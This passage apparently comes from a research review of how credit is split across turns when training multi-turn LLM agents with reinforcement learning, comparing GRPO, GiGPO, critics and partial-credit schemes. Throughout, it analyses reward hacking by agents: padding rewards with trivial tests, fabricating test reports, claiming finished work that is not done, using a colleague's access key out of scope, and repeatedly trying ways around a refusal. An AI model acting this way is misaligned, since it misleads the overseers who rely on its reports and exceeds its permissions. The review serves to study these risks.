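The episodes may also have been fairly short. In one set of 830 evaluation episodes, agents averaged 4.5 tool calls per episode. The method needs a short, known answer, so *TRACE* leaves open whether it would work for a software patch that spans several files.

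GiGPO did worse than GRPO on these search tasks, but it has done better on tasks where states recur. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated store. The success rate on ALFWorld was 70.3% with GRPO and 85.2% with GiGPO, and on WebShop it was 52.2% with GRPO and 62.3% with GiGPO. Fang's team notes that when states vary more, exact matching often leaves an action alone in its group, with nothing to compare it to. This could explain the poor results on search, where queries and documents vary widely.

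Fang and colleagues instead compare similar states, measuring similarity by the words in each state's description and giving closer matches more weight. They reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 67.1% on WebShop. Comparing words could miss fabrication, since a real test report and an invented one may contain the same words. Exact matching has a related problem. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping steps with the same observation, so two attempts with different code could be grouped together if their test output matched.

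A critic doesn't need matching states. Chen's team trained one to estimate values for whole turns and for the tokens within them, and reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reported variation comes from testing each trained model with three random seeds, so it doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ. In principle, such a critic could give a false sentence in a final message different credit from the true sentences around it, but only if the falsehood affected the score.

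### When equal credit works better

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, question whether aiming credit at particular turns helps. Their main experiment used retail tasks from tau2-bench, which are graded only on the final database. Success required a chain of five to eight tool calls. To exchange an item, for example, the agent had to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and then write the exchange to the database.

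The lookups are essential because they supply the order and product numbers for the exchange. But they don't change the database, so a program that measures progress by database changes doesn't count them. In 98% of episodes, all the measured progress came from a single turn. The checker therefore detected only between an eighth and a fifth of the chain.

For each random seed, Zhou and colleagues collected one batch of 48 episodes from Qwen3-14B and trained several copies of the model on it for a single update. Because every copy learned from the same episodes, differences between them came from the reward and the division of credit. One copy received an ordinary pass-or-fail score. The others received partial credit for the share of required database changes completed, with the resulting advantage given in full to every turn, concentrated on turns that showed progress, or concentrated on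 random turns.

The random version, the shuffled control, concentrates credit as much as the targeted version but removes the information about where progress occurred. If aiming credit at the right turns helps, the targeted version should do better.

| Training | Required database changes made on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Pass-or-fail score | 48.4% |
| Partial credit, every turn | 56.3% |
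| Partial credit, progress turns | 51.0% |
| Partial credit, random turns | 51.3% |

Concentrating credit on progress turns did worse than equal credit on all five seeds, by an average of 5.3 points. The shuffled control, run on only four seeds, scored 1.4 points higher than the targeted version (95% confidence interval −7 to +10). That interval is too wide to rule out that targeting progress turns helps as much as concentrating credit hurts.

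Five seeds is a small sample for such a noisy measurement. When Zhou's team retested four of the trained models on the same tasks, the scores changed by −4 to +16 points. The team therefore compared methods only within the same batch of tests, where both methods ran under the same random conditions.

A larger replication strengthens the evidence that concentrating credit hurts performance. The researchers trained ToolACE-2-8B, a model from a different family, on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Across 32 seeds, concentrating credit lowered the success rate by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.3).

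The main experiment also had a possible confound. Equal credit gave every turn the full advantage, while the concentrated versions split one advantage among fewer turns, so they gave less credit in total. The researchers limited the size of each update to compensate, then ran another test with 20 seeds in which the total credit was the same. Results were 4.8 points worse when that total went to one turn than when it was spread over all turns, and 1.7 points worse when it went to about three turns. Spreading it over every tool call made no clear difference.

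Limiting the comparison to a single update keeps the training episodes the same, because each model would generate different ones afterward. But it doesn't show how a full training run would turn out. The pass-or-fail score made Qwen3-14B worse after one update, whereas GRPO with a reward for correct final answers greatly improved the search agents in *TRACE* over a full run.

The two papers' results are otherwise compatible. Zhou's concentrated versions took credit away from the lookups, while *TRACE* keeps the outcome credit on every turn and adds credit for searches that make the answer more predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such methods help to the extent that they credit steps the checker can't see. In their simulations, concentrated credit did better only when the checker exposed about 80% of the chain. *TRACE* compared several formulas but didn't test a shuffled version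 of its credit, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the right turns.

### Extra turns that look like progress

A process reward, which scores intermediate turns, gives the agent another way to earn reward without doing the work. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.02 for each new test the agent writes and 1 for a correct repair. Sixty trivial tests would earn 1.2, more than the repair. Whenever a type of turn increases the agent's net reward, the agent has an incentive to repeat it until its budget runs out.

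Developers can reduce this incentive by rewarding changes in a measure of progress. If Φ is the measure after each turn, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k)=\Phi_T-\Phi_0$$

The total depends only on the start and the end, so an agent that undoes a step and repeats it earns nothing extra. The basic credit in *TRACE* has this property. In one episode, the agent got +5.86 for opening a news report that named the venue of a boxing match, then 0.00 for searching the report for the same information.

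*TRACE* gives up some of this protection to reward searches that lead to a useful page. Each call gets a weighted average of its own change and those of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose one call earns a basic credit of 2.46 and the calls around it earn nothing. If that call comes first in a longer episode, it gets 2.46/2.44, or 1.01, and no other call gets any credit. If two useless calls come before it, they get 0.65 and 0.81, which raises the total to 2.46. Training could make useless calls more common if they often come just before a useful one, although the low weight on turn credit limits the effect.

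Rewarding changes in a measure doesn't help if the agent can inflate the measure. The invented test report makes "240" more likely, and nothing later reverses this, so the agent keeps the credit.

A developer can also give partial credit only at the end, so that extra turns earn nothing by themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 long tasks into subtasks and calculate the score as

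$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *r* is the score for a subtask, between 0 and 1, and *w* is its weight. A program checks the files and outputs after the agent has stopped. Most of the reward depends on hidden cases, so an agent can't earn much by satisfying only the tests it can see.

The benchmark evaluates finished models, but its results show why partial credit could help in training. Across 782 runs by 17 models, only 6.4% scored at least 0.95, while 62.8% scored between 0.05 and 0.95. Ten of the models never got a full score. With pass-or-fail grading, many groups of attempts would contain only failures and give GRPO no training signal. In Zhou's retail experiment, partial credit raised the share of groups with differing scores from 65% to 90%.

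Partial credit also shows how much work remains when an agent stops. In 124 unresolved runs, the agent quit before its time ran out. Li and colleagues classify 14 of these as "false finishes", where the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 but hadn't satisfied the hidden checks. They conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is. However, seven of the 14 came from different models on the same legal task, so an unclear requirement could explain half of them.

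These counts record when agents stopped but not what they told the user. If a developer used the same score as the reward in training, an agent that stopped with a score of 0.87 would receive a reward of 0.87 whether its final message admitted the missing work or claimed everything was done.

### What finer credit does to the four behaviors

Neither *TRACE* nor Zhou's team measured false claims, fabricated tool use or side effects. *TRACE* recorded repeated searches, reopened documents and navigation errors, but its results are percentages of correct answers. Zhou's team measured database changes and task success. The main results from Fang's and Chen's teams are also success rates and task scores. Zhang's audit of 42 credit-assignment papers doesn't answer the question either, because it covers matters such as baselines, computing costs and uncertainty.

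Without such measurements, we have to infer the effects from how the methods work. An accurate critic would give roughly zero credit each time to an action that doesn't affect the grade, such as deleting two unused templates. Under GRPO, that credit averages out only over many attempts. Training with an accurate critic should therefore be less likely to reinforce the deletion by chance, but it wouldn't discourage it.

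An out-of-scope action that improves the grade gets clearer reinforcement. In the earlier example, using a colleague's access key raised the pass rate from 30% to 45%. An accurate critic would consistently give that turn about +0.15 credit, so the agent could learn the habit from fewer episodes.

If an agent tries nine ways around a refusal and only the ninth works, GRPO reinforces all nine equally. A critic that credits each turn only for the immediate change in the critic's prediction would give most of the credit to the successful attempt. The agent would then learn less to persist and more to use the method that got past the refusal. With λ near 1, much of the credit would still reach the earlier attempts.

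Dividing credit among turns can also undervalue honest checking. The agent that searched the boxing report a second time got no credit for that turn, because the answer was already clear. An agent that reruns its tests before reporting may also get no credit for doing so if the tests confirm what it expected. The check makes the report more trustworthy but doesn't raise the probability of the reference answer, and under a length penalty it would reduce the agent's reward.

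When the final grade is accurate, however, finer credit can identify the turn where an agent began to rely on bad evidence. In another episode from *TRACE*, the agent had found enough evidence for the right answer, "Leap of Faith". It then searched a page of results for the phrase "loft drop trust exercise" and found it only because the page repeated the agent's own earlier query. The agent took this as evidence and gave the phrase as its answer. That search received a credit of −4.83, while two of the earlier searches kept credits of +1.47 and +1.49. GRPO would have given them all the same penalty.

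This is close to fabricated tool use, since the agent mistook its own words for a tool's evidence. But the search got negative credit because it led away from the right answer. The method doesn't check where evidence comes from, so the same mistake could have received positive credit if the agent's phrase had happened to be right.

Researchers could test these predictions by training copies of a model with different ways of dividing credit and counting the invented results in their transcripts. They would need to run the test once with a grader that accepts invented results and once with a grader that rejects them. Dividing credit more finely should make fabrication increase sooner with the first grader and decrease sooner with the second.
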